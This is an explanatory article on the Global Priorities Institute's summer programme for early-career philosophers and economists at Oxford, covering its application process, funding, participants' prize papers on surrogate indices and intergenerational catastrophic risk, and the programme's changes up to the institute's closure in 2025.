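# The Global Priorities Institute's Early Career Conference Programme at Oxford

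## What was the Early Career Conference Programme, and how did it work?

The Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP) was a summer research visit to the University of Oxford for doctoral students and other early-career researchers in philosophy and economics. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at the university, hosted the visitors, supervised their projects and held a conference at the end of the visit where they presented their work. The programme began in 2018 as the Summer Research Visitor Programme, and in 2023 GPI merged it into a successor, the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

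### The institute and its subject

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 and worked in philosophy and economics, and later also in psychology. According to the history it left on its website, its mission was both to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good and to interest other academics in those questions, many of which universities had neglected. In *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2018-19*, its director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, put its funding up to then at £2.5 million in grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, and £3 million from other private donors.

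GPI called its subject global priorities research, meaning academic research on how to use limited resources to do the most good. Nobody can solve every problem, and Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues write in GPI's research agenda that some ways of helping are vastly more cost-effective than others. To find the better ones, a donor or a government has to decide how to value different outcomes, how to predict an action's effects, how to act when those predictions are uncertain, and what to measure when the thing that matters can't be measured directly.

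People disagree somewhat about what counts as global priorities research. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2020), then GPI's assistant director, defined it more broadly than the comparison of causes in a talk titled *An introduction to global priorities research*. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gave the example of research on whether people now live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. The answer would bear on what anyone should do, but the research doesn't compare causes.

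Much of GPI's own work concerned longtermism, the view that the effects of actions on the very long-run future mainly determine which actions are best. Greaves and colleagues start from the premises that all the effects of an action count, including the indirect ones, and that an effect has the same weight wherever and whenever it occurs. The second premise implies what economists call a zero rate of pure time preference, meaning that a benefit is not worth less merely because it comes later. Humans and other sentient beings could survive for an extremely long time, so if both premises are right, the best available policies may well differ most in their effects on the far future.

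The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee or steer effects centuries away, so a person can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, an economist, thought it natural for economists to be sceptical about such predictions, since they forecast poorly even a few years ahead. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at GPI, wrote one of the institute's early working papers on a version of this objection.

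GPI chose longtermism as its main focus in the academic year 2018-19. In the agenda, Greaves and colleagues justify the choice by saying that the ideas seem plausible, would overturn a good deal if correct, and had received little academic attention. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan added in a talk that the choice was partly tactical, because researchers with a narrow common subject can build on one another's ideas. In the same talk, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan denied that GPI existed to defend longtermism and invited sceptical work. The agenda's second part covered setting priorities among causes in general, so ECCP applicants did not have to be longtermists or even choose a longtermist topic.

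### Why GPI invited outsiders

Greaves explained in the annual report that GPI did not spend all its money on its own staff because part of its mission was to increase the amount of global priorities research by academics elsewhere. GPI therefore put a lot of effort into finding academics with related interests who might move into its areas, and the ECCP was one of its main ways of working with the younger ones.

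GPI also used the programme to recruit. Greaves wrote that GPI was building its "hiring pipeline" through its workshops and the ECCP, and that it especially wanted economists. Everyone on its research team with a doctorate was then a philosopher. The imbalance extended to the visitors. In a late 2018 update, GPI reported that it had filled all the places for philosophers in the following summer's programme but still had some for economists.

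Both aims fit the kind of project GPI preferred. According to Greaves, visitors in 2019 often worked on something unconnected to their earlier research. A doctoral student could try out the field without committing a thesis to it, and GPI's researchers could see how the student handled GPI's questions. By 2022, GPI openly said in its call for applications that it was particularly interested in people who might later move into related research, either as full-time staff at GPI or in academic posts elsewhere.

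### A participant's month in 2022

The 2022 edition, the last under the ECCP name, ran from 6 June to 1 July. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) took applications jointly with the Forethought Foundation, a partner organisation that ran the Global Priorities Fellowship, which offered a stipend and network to graduate students and postdocs. Applicants for the visit had to be doctoral students in philosophy or economics, or early-career postdocs or faculty members, and had to be free for all four weeks. Master's students could apply only for the fellowship. GPI preferred applicants with some experience of global priorities research, or at least an interest in it.

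Applicants submitted a curriculum vitae of up to four pages, the names of two referees, a short personal statement and a research proposal of up to one page. After the deadline, GPI sent the referees a short form instead of asking them for letters. In the personal statement, applicants explained why they wanted to come and what they knew about global priorities research or effective altruism, the social movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

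GPI accepted proposals ranging from a detailed plan to a brief note on which parts of its research agenda appealed to the applicant. The proposal did not need an original line of argument, but it had to name at least one topic and say why that topic was especially valuable for the applicant to work on. Doctoral students more often have to show that a question is new or that the literature has left it open. Applicants also had to do global priorities research on a small scale, by deciding how best to use their own month. GPI pointed them to a separate document on how to choose a project.

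GPI aimed to contact shortlisted candidates before 15 February. Past participants could not formally reapply, but GPI invited them to get in touch if they wanted to come back.

In Oxford, each participant worked on one project. It could come from GPI's research agenda or elsewhere, as long as it suited the institute's mission, and GPI encouraged participants to start something new. Harry R. Lloyd, a doctoral student in philosophy at Yale, worked on the ethics of time discounting, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Meet our 2022 Summer Research Fellows* (2022). This is the question of whether later benefits should count for less than earlier ones, which bears directly on the second premise of longtermism.

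A member of GPI's core research team supervised each project. GPI could also offer the economists help from Antony Millner and Julian Jamison, both established academics, and from more senior visitors from outside. Participants discussed their drafts and ideas with GPI's researchers and one another, and GPI expected them to give feedback as well as receive it.

Participants were invited to the 10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, a two-day academic meeting on 27 and 28 June, in the programme's last week. The invitation was valuable to students because such places were hard for them to get. The Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research* explains that people attended the series mainly by invitation, and that GPI preferred experienced researchers for the smaller workshops because the field already had so many junior ones. The Global Priorities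 Institute's *10th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* gives the schedule for one day, when Benjamin Tereick spoke on short-term proxies for long-term forecasts, Timothy Williamson spoke on attitudes to risk and tiny probabilities, and a panel discussed future research on long-run population growth. The talks and panel took up three hours and forty minutes. The organisers left nearly three hours more for breaks and one-to-one meetings, which suggests that they valued these conversations highly.

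The visit ended with the conference that gave the programme its name, where every participant presented a project. GPI usually awarded a prize for the best paper from each edition, though not always immediately. It announced the prize for the 2021 participants together with the winners of a wider competition, its 2022 Prizes in Global Priorities Research.

### What GPI paid for

GPI covered travel to Oxford and accommodation for the whole 2022 visit. Participants' stipends came from the Global Priorities Fellowship, the other half of the joint scheme, which everyone on the ECCP received automatically unless they opted out. The fellowship paid £5,000 for the first year, and fellows could apply to renew the stipend for a second. Postdocs did not get the stipend. The fellowship also included optional sessions with a productivity coach and an invitation to a fellows' event in Oxford.

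The Forethought Foundation had already offered the same sum in *Global Priorities Fellowship*, an advertisement from November 2018. It offered master's and doctoral students £5,000 a year, with possible extensions until the end of their degree, and encouraged them to spend it on research costs such as conference fees or computer equipment. Fellows who needed full doctoral funding had to apply for it separately. The stipend was therefore a supplement to a student's existing income, and it did not require a month's stay in Oxford.

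### The call for summer 2019

In 2018, the Global Priorities Institute's *Call for Applications* advertised a Summer Research Visitor Programme from 28 April to 22 June 2019. The visit was to last eight weeks, the length of Oxford's Trinity Term and twice the length of the visit in 2022, the year of the last ECCP. The dates were somewhat flexible, and GPI was prepared to add a second period later in the summer if enough people could not attend the first. Neither this call nor the one for 2022 explains the difference in length.

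Applications in 2018 had two deadlines, 31 July and 30 November, and GPI warned that fewer places might be available in the second round. Applicants needed two or three academic reference letters, sent directly by the referees, including one from their doctoral supervisor if they had one. The other application materials were much the same as in 2022. GPI already accepted vague proposals and promised not to penalise them. Applicants who sent a concrete plan had to say how willing they would be to drop it for a project that interested GPI more.

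In 2018, GPI also told applicants how it would choose among them, which it did not do in the 2022 call. The main criteria were academic excellence and the potential to produce high-quality research on themes of interest to the institute. For the first, GPI expected the people it chose to be at least as good as a strong doctoral student at a leading department. For the second, an aptitude for interdisciplinary work was an advantage. Knowledge of effective altruism and an interest in it also helped, but were not required.

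The bigger change was in what happened after arrival. GPI told the 2018 applicants that they would "own" their projects and work largely independently. They could talk regularly with the institute's researchers, present at its work-in-progress seminar and attend its weekly seminar series. GPI offered travel and accommodation, but its call for applications contains no mention of a supervisor, a closing conference, a prize or a stipend.

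The 2018 call does not reliably describe what visitors did in summer 2019, because some of the plans had changed by the time they came. Greaves reported that the 14 participants that year stayed for up to about eight weeks, worked closely with a GPI researcher and presented their projects at a final conference, with a prize for the best write-up. The conference format therefore dates from 2019 at the latest.

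### Women and other under-represented groups

A programme that recruits people into a field can reproduce the field's demographic make-up. In its 2020-21 report, the Global Priorities Institute acknowledged that it had "low demographic diversity (with a heavy preponderance of white males)", and that philosophy, economics and the effective altruism movement had the same problem. It feared a feedback loop in which the imbalance puts off researchers from under-represented groups and the field loses their talent.

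GPI dealt with gender first, setting targets during 2020-21 for women's participation in its outreach, including visitor programmes and external workshops. The targets were somewhat above the proportion of women in the two disciplines from which it recruited, and GPI met them in most cases. The report contains no figures for the targets or the results, so we can't tell how the ECCP in particular did. The targets were also modest. Both disciplines are male-dominated, so a programme could meet its target and still consist mostly of men. GPI seems to have seen targets as only a start, because it was also running a project to find out what else it should do.

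GPI also ran a separate event, the Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research. The first was held from 26 to 29 June 2022, during the ECCP's final week, and 23 students attended. The second ran from 18 to 21 June 2023. The organisers wrote in GPI's *2023 open student workshop in global priorities research* that they held the workshop because people who study political, moral and empirical questions need a range of perspectives to reduce bias and blind spots, and because the field should attract the best talent whatever its background.

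The 2023 workshop was for members of groups under-represented in the field. The Global Priorities Institute's *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)* lists, among others, women, people of colour, people with disabilities, first-generation students, people from the Global South and trans and non-binary people. GPI expected mostly graduate students in philosophy or economics but would also consider exceptional undergraduates near the end of their degrees, who could not have applied to the ECCP. It selected participants based on academic merit and potential as well as membership of an under-represented group.

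Over the four days, the students attended the 12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research, had individual coaching on their careers and research, and heard talks about academic life. Effective Ventures, a partner organisation, paid for their travel and accommodation. GPI also promised to cover visa costs, and said it might have extra money for anyone who still could not afford to come.

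## Who took part, and what did they write?

The ECCP had 14 participants in 2019 and, according to the Global Priorities Institute, 26 in 2021, when it ran from 7 June to 2 July. The institute wrote in November 2018 that it had run its first summer programme, but no participant numbers are publicly available for 2018, 2020 or 2022.

There is no full public list of participants for any year. Public documents confirm that four people took part: David Rhys Bernard in 2019, Fikri Pitsuwan and Philipp Schoenegger in 2021, and Harry R. Lloyd, a Yale philosopher who worked on time discounting, in 2022. Three are known because the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) honoured their papers, so they are probably not typical. It is also hard to trace papers to the programme. For example, GPI lists a working paper by Lloyd on time discounting, but it dates from 2021, the year before the visit.

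Participants in 2022 normally became Global Priorities Fellows as well, but the list of fellows also includes people who did not take part that year. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* profiles 37 people in the 2022 cohort, including master's students and doctoral students in law and psychology, who were not eligible for the ECCP. Bernard is on the list too, three years after attending. Basil Halperin, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, was in the same cohort, but there is no public record that Halperin attended the ECCP.

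### Bernard and the problem of waiting

GPI gave its 2019 paper prize to Bernard, then a doctoral student at the Paris School of Economics. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020) tested a method for predicting a policy's long-term effects using only its early results.

Researchers usually measure a policy's effect with a randomised controlled trial, in which they decide by lot who receives a treatment and compare those people with the rest. To measure the effect on children's incomes as adults, they have to follow thousands of people for decades. In a talk about the paper, Bernard pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended deworming charities mostly because of a single trial, which had found effects on income and food consumption 15 years later. Few such long trials exist, and a government that starts one now will not have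 the results in time for its current decisions.

Medical researchers often deal with this by using a surrogate outcome, a short-term measurement that predicts a long-term outcome. To predict how an operation affects life expectancy, they measure how much it shrinks a tumour and combine this with what they know about tumour size and mortality. The prediction is sound if the operation affects survival only through the size of the tumour. But social policies rarely work through a single channel. A cash transfer could affect a child's schooling, health and confidence, and each of these could affect later income.

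Bernard's project seems to have developed during 2019. Bernard's abstract for a talk that July, in the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019), described predicting adult income from one surrogate, test scores at age 11. The prize paper instead tested a method that uses many surrogates. Athey, Chetty and colleagues had developed this method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019) because the effects of many policies appear only after long delays.

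### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and includes who received the treatment, each person's characteristics beforehand and their short-term outcomes, but not their long-term outcomes. The other is observational data, such as a household survey, and includes the same characteristics and short-term outcomes, plus the long-term outcomes.

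The researchers first use the observational data to build a model that predicts the long-term outcome. They then apply this model to everyone in the experiment. Finally, they treat the predictions as if they were real outcomes and compare the treatment group's average with the control group's. If Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term outcomes and X the background characteristics, the surrogate index is

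h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated in the observational data,

where E means the expected, or average, value. In a simple randomised trial, the predicted effect is

average of h(S, X) in the treatment group − average of h(S, X) in the control group.

Suppose a training course raises the share of people in work after one year from 50% to 60%. A survey shows that people in work at that point later earn £20,000 a year on average and the others £14,000. The predicted average is £17,600 for people who took the course (60% of £20,000 plus 40% of £14,000) and £17,000 for the control group. The predicted effect of the course is therefore £600 a year.

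Three assumptions have to hold for this figure to be right:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same background characteristics, treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Comparability.** People with the same short-term outcomes and characteristics must have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both data sets. If the survey dates from an economic boom, a job after one year may have been worth more then than it is now.
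- **Surrogacy.** Once researchers know a person's short-term outcomes and characteristics, knowing whether that person was treated must not help them predict the long-term outcome any better.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. It fails, for example, if the treatment also works through a channel nobody measured. If the course gives people skills that add £200 to average earnings without affecting whether they have a job after one year, the true effect is £800 and the method underestimates it by a quarter.

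It can also fail because of a hidden cause that affects both the surrogate and the long-term outcome. For example, motivated people may be more likely to have a job after one year and may earn more later anyway. If the job itself adds only £4,000 to later earnings, and the rest of the £6,000 gap comes from motivation, the course is worth £400 and the prediction of £600 is too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of overestimates from this kind of confounding. Using many surrogates helps mainly with missing channels, so to deal with hidden causes researchers need good background data or a different method, such as the one proposed in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

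### The test in Colombia

Bernard's idea was to hide the long-term results of trials that had already run for a long time and see whether the method could recover them. The data came from two trials of cash payments to school students in Colombia. In San Cristóbal, one group received $30 every two months while enrolled in school. Another received $20 every two months and $50 at the start of each school year. In Suba, students received $20 every two months and $300 if they went on to tertiary education. The researchers who ran the trials had followed the students for 12 years and found no long-term effect from either San Cristóbal scheme, but a positive one from the Suba scheme.

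To test the Suba scheme, Bernard treated Suba as the experiment and removed its long-term outcomes. San Cristóbal was the observational data, without the information on who had been paid. Bernard then swapped the two places to test the other schemes. The outcomes to predict were whether students had enrolled in tertiary education by 2016, whether they had enrolled on time, and whether they had graduated.

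With all the short-term outcomes available, the method's predictions all fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the trial's data, and many were close to its centre. When Bernard then used only secondary school enrolment from 2006 to 2008, the predictions were near zero and far from the trial's results. Adding information on repeated grades and dropping out made almost no difference, and adding secondary school graduation helped only slightly. But enrolment in tertiary education by 2012 alone gave much better predictions.

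Bernard admitted that this was not surprising, since students who had enrolled by 2012 would be more likely to have enrolled or graduated by 2016. The conclusion was that the method worked well over about five years but poorly over about ten, because it lacked good early surrogates. A ten-year prediction might therefore succeed if researchers had known what to measure at the start and had measured it.

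The discussant at Bernard's talk knew of no earlier test of the method with several surrogates, but thought this one fairly easy to pass because two of the three schemes had effects close to zero. If a scheme changes neither short-term nor long-term outcomes, almost any sensible method will correctly predict no effect. The discussant wanted more tests, especially on schemes with larger effects.

The results also bear on longtermism. Bernard argued that if economists struggle to predict effects over ten years, even with a randomised trial, people should be sceptical of strong claims about effects in 50 or 100 years. This doesn't refute longtermism, because the paper tested only one method on education outcomes, and Bernard thought other disciplines might well have better ones. GPI gave the paper its prize even though it made longtermism, one of the institute's central ideas, look harder to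 apply.

### Nine trials instead of two

Bernard, Lee and Wang answered much of the discussant's criticism in a new version of *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023). Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang worked at GPI, and Bernard had moved to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They used nine studies of programmes in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa, including cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment.

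They also changed the test by building each study's prediction model from its control group and applying it to the treatment and control groups together. This made comparability much easier to satisfy, because both sets of data came from the same place and time. A government that has to use a survey from elsewhere could get larger errors.

The authors compared five ways of building the model, each with and without background characteristics. One was the M-lasso, which they invented. An ordinary lasso is a form of regression that drops variables with little predictive value. The M-lasso keeps a short-term outcome if it helps to predict either the long-term outcome or who received the treatment, so it is less likely to miss a channel through which the treatment works.

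All ten versions underestimated the effects on average, by between 0.049 and 0.069 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people, which lets researchers compare outcomes as different as income and health.) These errors are small, but the average effect in the trials was only 0.105. The M-lasso without background characteristics underestimated the effects by 0.050, about half of that average. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as that of the best ordinary lasso.

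The predictions underestimated larger effects by more. On average across the studies, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would give a prediction of about 0.09. Bernard and colleagues concluded that random error in the trials could not explain this pattern alone. They blamed missing surrogates and bias in the prediction model. If a programme helps people in several ways and researchers measure only some of them, the prediction leaves out part of the benefit, like the £200 in the training example.

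Most versions did better without the background characteristics, although in theory these should help to remove hidden causes. The authors suggest that leaving them out raised the estimates, offsetting part of the underestimate. If so, the better result was partly luck, and they do not claim it would hold elsewhere.

The new version also weakened the prize paper's main finding. With nine trials, the evidence was inconclusive on whether a longer gap between surrogates and outcomes made the error worse. The method showed some sign of doing better on simpler programmes. The difference between five and ten years may therefore be due more to which variables the Colombian researchers happened to collect than to time itself.

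Bernard and colleagues still recommend the index in some cases, partly because there is often no better alternative. Its standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, were on average 52% of those from the actual long-term results. Researchers using long-term results would need a trial almost four times as large to match that precision. The index is more precise because it leaves out the many chance events that affect people's later lives but are unrelated to the treatment. However, this precision can make an estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

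The authors also suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems too generous for any single estimate, because the method underestimates effects only on average. Some of the individual errors were zero or positive, and hidden causes can push an estimate well above the truth. This matters in practice because companies now use surrogate indices in their own experiments. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners even use "surrogate index" to mean a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor, which is much cruder than the method Bernard tested.

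### The 2021 prize: selfish generations and dangerous technology

The Global Priorities Institute awarded the 2021 ECCP prize to Fikri Pitsuwan, an economist at ETH Zurich, and commended a paper by Schoenegger. At the same time, it announced the winners of its open Prizes in Global Priorities Research, including Jeffrey Sanford Russell for the best overall paper, but winning one of these prizes doesn't show a link with the ECCP. There is no public record of an ECCP prizewinner for 2018, 2020 or 2022.

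In *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) studies new technologies that benefit the people who use them but could cause a catastrophe that harms others. The paper shows that selfish generations can underuse these technologies, as well as overuse them as one would expect.

In the model, each generation lives for two periods, and only the young choose whether to use the technology. Using it gives them a guaranteed benefit, s. Nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, each use has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe, which reduces the payoff of everyone alive by 1. Pitsuwan assumes λ is greater than s, so nobody would use a technology they knew to be dangerous.

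For illustration, let s be 0.3 and λ be 0.4, and suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous. Using it brings a benefit of 0.3 and an expected cost of 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so a generation that thinks only about the present will go ahead. If no catastrophe follows, people become more optimistic. Where p is the old probability of danger, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

new p = p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)] = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

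The expected cost is now only 0.15, and the next generation has even more reason to use the technology. But the earlier generation, now old, gets none of the new benefit and would still suffer in a catastrophe. A generation that foresees this may avoid the technology when young so as not to encourage its successors. Later generations then lose the chance to learn whether the technology is safe. But the young also ignore the harm they may do to the old, which leads to too much use.

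Pitsuwan finds many possible equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which no generation would gain by acting differently on its own. In each, people use the technology only if they think the probability of danger is below some threshold. Some thresholds are higher than a planner who cared about all generations would choose, and others are lower. With the right discount rate, one equilibrium matches the planner's choice exactly, even though every generation is selfish. Pitsuwan calls this result "surprising, yet sensitive". The main obstacle to a good outcome is harm to others if people discount the future too heavily, and lost information, which the planner values for the sake of later generations, if they discount it too little.

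Giving the old an equal say makes things worse, because only the equilibria with too little use remain. A political system that gives the old some power but favours the young supports the best outcome most often. These conclusions depend on a very simple model, which Pitsuwan warns cannot produce numbers for policy. The catastrophe in the main version is also temporary, but an extension covers permanent ones, which worry longtermists most.

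The paper began as a chapter of Pitsuwan's doctoral thesis. Pitsuwan did part of the research at the ECCP in 2021, with guidance from Antony Millner and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan. The programme therefore helped develop an existing project, although GPI encouraged participants to start new ones.

### Schoenegger's experiment on charitable giving

The commended paper, *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022), reports an experiment on whether personality explains people's attitudes to charities that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal. It compares a soup kitchen, where a donation almost certainly buys soup, with a charity that tries to prevent nuclear war. A donor to the second charity does not know whether a crisis will arise, or whether the charity could do anything about it.

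The researchers recruited 1,506 people, representative of the UK population, and analysed the answers of the 1,245 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Participants earned 75p by filling in questionnaires and could then give some of it away. Most chose between two real charities, one safe and one a long shot, and later decided whether to give to a single charity picked at random. The researchers expected people who disliked risk to prefer the safe charities, and optimists and people who were good with numbers to favour the long shots.

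They found little or no evidence for any of these effects, with one exception. People motivated purely by the good a donation does, not by the pleasure of giving, donated more to long-shot charities when they saw only one charity. Further tests suggested the other effects were absent or negligible, a stronger result than failing to find them. Only 75p was at stake, though, so people may have behaved differently from donors who give large sums.

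### How much of the work was about AI?

None of the four documented projects was mainly about artificial intelligence. Pitsuwan lists AI among examples of risky technologies, with engineered viruses, geoengineering and nuclear power, and suggests that the "safe" option in the model could mean not advancing AI until society knows more about its dangers. There is no full list of participants' projects, so the share that concerned AI is unknown.

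The fellowship profiles give only a rough idea of the wider group's interests. Six of the 37 fellows in 2022 mention AI or automation. Nicholas Emery-Xu, for instance, studied how machine learning affects innovation and growth, and Jen Semler worked on whether artificial systems can be moral agents. Halperin's profile lists monetary economics and long-run growth, but not AI. GPI's staff wrote many papers on AI, but not as part of the ECCP.

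### Did the programme make a difference?

The Global Priorities Institute wrote, on the page it left online when it closed, that its summer programme had "introduced many early-career researchers to global priorities research". The page lists the universities people went to after the institute's separate predoctoral programme in economics, but has no such list for the ECCP.

The few participants' careers that are known fit what GPI hoped for. Bernard continued the prize project with two GPI researchers, and Schoenegger later wrote a paper with GPI's psychologist Lucius Caviola. But GPI selected people who already had some interest in the field, and they might have done similar work without a summer in Oxford. A comparison with unsuccessful applicants would help show whether the programme made a difference, but there is no public record of one.

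GPI wrote in its 2020-21 report that it had no agreed quantitative indicators of progress towards goals such as encouraging others to work on relevant topics. Instead it relied on what it called "crude indicators", such as the number of papers published, regardless of their quality or influence. In 2021 it began to design better indicators, but it paused the work when its research manager resigned, and planned to resume once it had hired a successor.

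## How did the programme change, and what happened when the institute closed?

Between 2018 and 2023, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) renamed its summer programme twice, halved the length of the visit and began asking participants to plan a project instead of presenting one. GPI did not run the programme in 2024, and it closed in the summer when it had expected to hold the next one.

| Year | Name | Dates | What is known |
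|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summer Research Visitor Programme | Unknown | First edition |
| 2019 | ECCP, first advertised under the old name | 28 April to 22 June (as advertised) | Visits of up to about eight weeks, with a closing conference |
| 2020 | ECCP | One month, dates unknown | Applications due 10 January; no record of whether it ran |
| 2021 | ECCP | 7 June to 2 July | Ran; no record of whether participants came to Oxford |
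| 2022 | ECCP | 6 June to 1 July | Last edition under this name |
| 2023 | Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship | 12 June to 7 July | First edition after the merger |
| 2024 | – | – | No programme |
| 2025 | Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship | 15 June to 10 July (expected) | No record of whether it ran; GPI closed at the end of July |

### From 2018 to 2022

In November 2018, the Global Priorities Institute still called the programme the Summer Research Visitor Programme, both for the edition it had just run and for the 2019 edition it was filling. In the annual report GPI published in December 2019, Greaves called the 2019 edition the ECCP and counted it as the programme's second year, so GPI regarded the two names as belonging to one programme. In the 2018-19 academic year, GPI also hosted ten academics more senior than the early-career visitors for varying periods, mostly in the summer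 so that the two groups would overlap.

GPI planned a one-month visit for 2020, again ending in a conference. Applications closed on 10 January. GPI then cancelled the workshop planned for 16 and 17 March 2020 and held the next four online during the pandemic. It also ran a free online seminar every Friday in June 2020, according to *EA Organization Updates May 2020* (2020), a round-up of news from effective altruism organisations. There is no public record of whether the 2020 ECCP moved online, went ahead in some other form or was cancelled.

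It is also unclear whether the 2021 participants came to Oxford. GPI's report for that academic year described its workshops, two annual lectures and senior visits as remote, but did not give a location for the ECCP. The June workshop, held in the programme's third week, was online. Comparing the 26 participants of 2021 with the 14 of 2019, who stayed in Oxford for up to two months, could therefore be misleading.

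The 2022 visit was in Oxford. GPI's plans for that year included targets for staying in touch with past ECCP participants. A four-week visit gave GPI little influence over what students did after they went home, and GPI tried to address this in the next version of the programme.

### The merger of 2023

GPI and the Forethought Foundation had been bringing their two programmes closer together for years. They advertised them separately in 2018, gave them a common deadline for 2020 and had a joint application by 2022. In the 2022 call, GPI used the same words to describe the purpose of both, which was to create a community of early-career researchers, help them exchange research and support their careers. Little remained to merge except the names and the admissions, and GPI did not publicly give a reason for merging those too.

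The programme's content changed more than its administration did. PhilEvents' *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, a notice in an online calendar of philosophy events, describes the new format. Fellows still spent four weeks in Oxford with a supervisor, but they used the time to write a proposal for a research project on a question central to doing good effectively. At the closing workshop, they presented their proposals to one another and received feedback.

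GPI then encouraged them to do the research at home and to meet their supervisor during the following year. Those who finished the project, or a closely related one, could present it at GPI's workshop the next June, where GPI would give a prize for the best paper. GPI also invited the whole cohort back for a reunion at the same time, partly so they could meet the new fellows.

The new schedule was more realistic. Four weeks is a short time to choose an unfamiliar question, read the literature and produce something worth presenting, so a student has good reason to bring work that is already half done, as Pitsuwan did in 2021. Starting something new had been optional under the ECCP, but the Global Priorities Institute's call for 2025 required applicants to be "able and willing to develop a new research project". It also asked them for two or three rough ideas, whereas applicants in 2022 had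 needed only one topic.

The drawback was that the hardest work now came after the visit. A fellow who went home with a good proposal still had a thesis to write, and might see the supervisor only once. The prize and the chance to speak in Oxford gave fellows some reason to finish, but GPI would not know for a year who had.

From 2023, the merger also opened the Oxford visit to master's students. The 2023 notice was for philosophers and economists, but in the call for 2025 GPI said it would also consider psychologists, though it expected to take only a few. This was partly a return to earlier practice. In the call for 2019 (PhilEvents' *CFA*), GPI had invited people from "other relevant fields", a phrase it had dropped by 2022.

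Fellows received £5,000, as before, unless they were no longer graduate students. The fellowship could previously be renewed for a second year, but the 2023 notice does not mention renewal. In the call for 2025, the amount was still "to be confirmed".

### Why there was no fellowship in 2024

The 2023 fellows' reunion was due to coincide with GPI's workshop in June 2024. That workshop took place on 13 and 14 June at St Anne's College, according to PhilEvents' *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. GPI ran no fellowship that year, so there were no new fellows for the 2023 cohort to meet. There is no public record of a prize, or of how many of the 2023 cohort finished their projects.

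In 2024, Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto who had become GPI's director in 2023, explained why GPI had skipped a year of the fellowship. Some people outside GPI had linked the gap to a shortage of money. Vivalt agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously" but denied that this was the reason. The fellowship took up a great deal of researchers' time, all at one point in the year, so GPI could not easily make up for it. GPI had also concluded that it could run the programme less often, choose more strictly and still get most of the benefit. Vivalt said that the few best participants had brought much higher "returns" than the average one. Doctoral students in economics often take six years, so an occasional programme could still catch most of the promising ones. The lower cost was a side benefit.

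To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose 20 people apply each year for 20 places. Four of them would each produce 10 units of useful research as a result of the visit, and the other 16 would produce one unit each. Two annual programmes would yield 112 units. If GPI instead ran one programme every two years and picked the best 20 of the 40 applicants, it would get all eight who would produce 10 units and 12 of the others. They would produce 92 units in total, which is 82% of the benefit for half the work.

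The saving depends on GPI being able to recognise the best people from their applications, and on applicants being willing and able to wait. If GPI in effect chose at random, it would on average get only 56 units, half the benefit for half the work. If two of the outstanding eight had left the field or finished their degrees by the time the programme ran, the total would fall to 74 units, or 66%.

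Vivalt's point about six-year doctorates answers the second worry for economists, but not for the master's students GPI had only just begun to admit, whose courses are much shorter. As for the first worry, Vivalt did not say how GPI had measured the returns. In 2021 it had no agreed way of measuring whether it was encouraging other people's research, and there is no public record that it found one later. It is plausible that a few people account for most of the results, a pattern Vivalt noted is common in recruitment, but it is much less clear that GPI could identify those people in advance.

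### The plan for 2025

GPI expected the next fellowship to run from 15 June to 10 July 2025, and its *Current job openings* also gave 2025 as the year of the next programme. At the top of the fellowship's own page, GPI said that applications would open in autumn or winter 2024. But further down, it expected them to open in autumn or winter 2025, months after the programme would have finished. The second date could be a mistake, or GPI could have started to postpone the programme and updated only part of the page.

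Whether the 2025 fellowship took place is unknown. GPI usually held a large workshop every June, but the 15th workshop in the series was in December 2024 and the 16th was in June 2026, so there was none in the weeks when the fellows would have been in Oxford. GPI could still have run the fellowship without a workshop.

GPI was also changing directors. Greaves had stepped down in 2022, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had filled in until Vivalt arrived. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons when explaining the 2024 decision, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, was to become acting director. Vivalt wrote as if GPI would keep working with outside researchers, and did not mention any plan to close.

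### The closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, seven and a half years after it opened. On the page it left online, GPI called its summer fellowship "successful", listed its publications and wrote that a community of interested researchers would continue to explore many threads of its work. It did not say why it was closing, and no known public statement by the University of Oxford, GPI's directors or its funders gives the reason.

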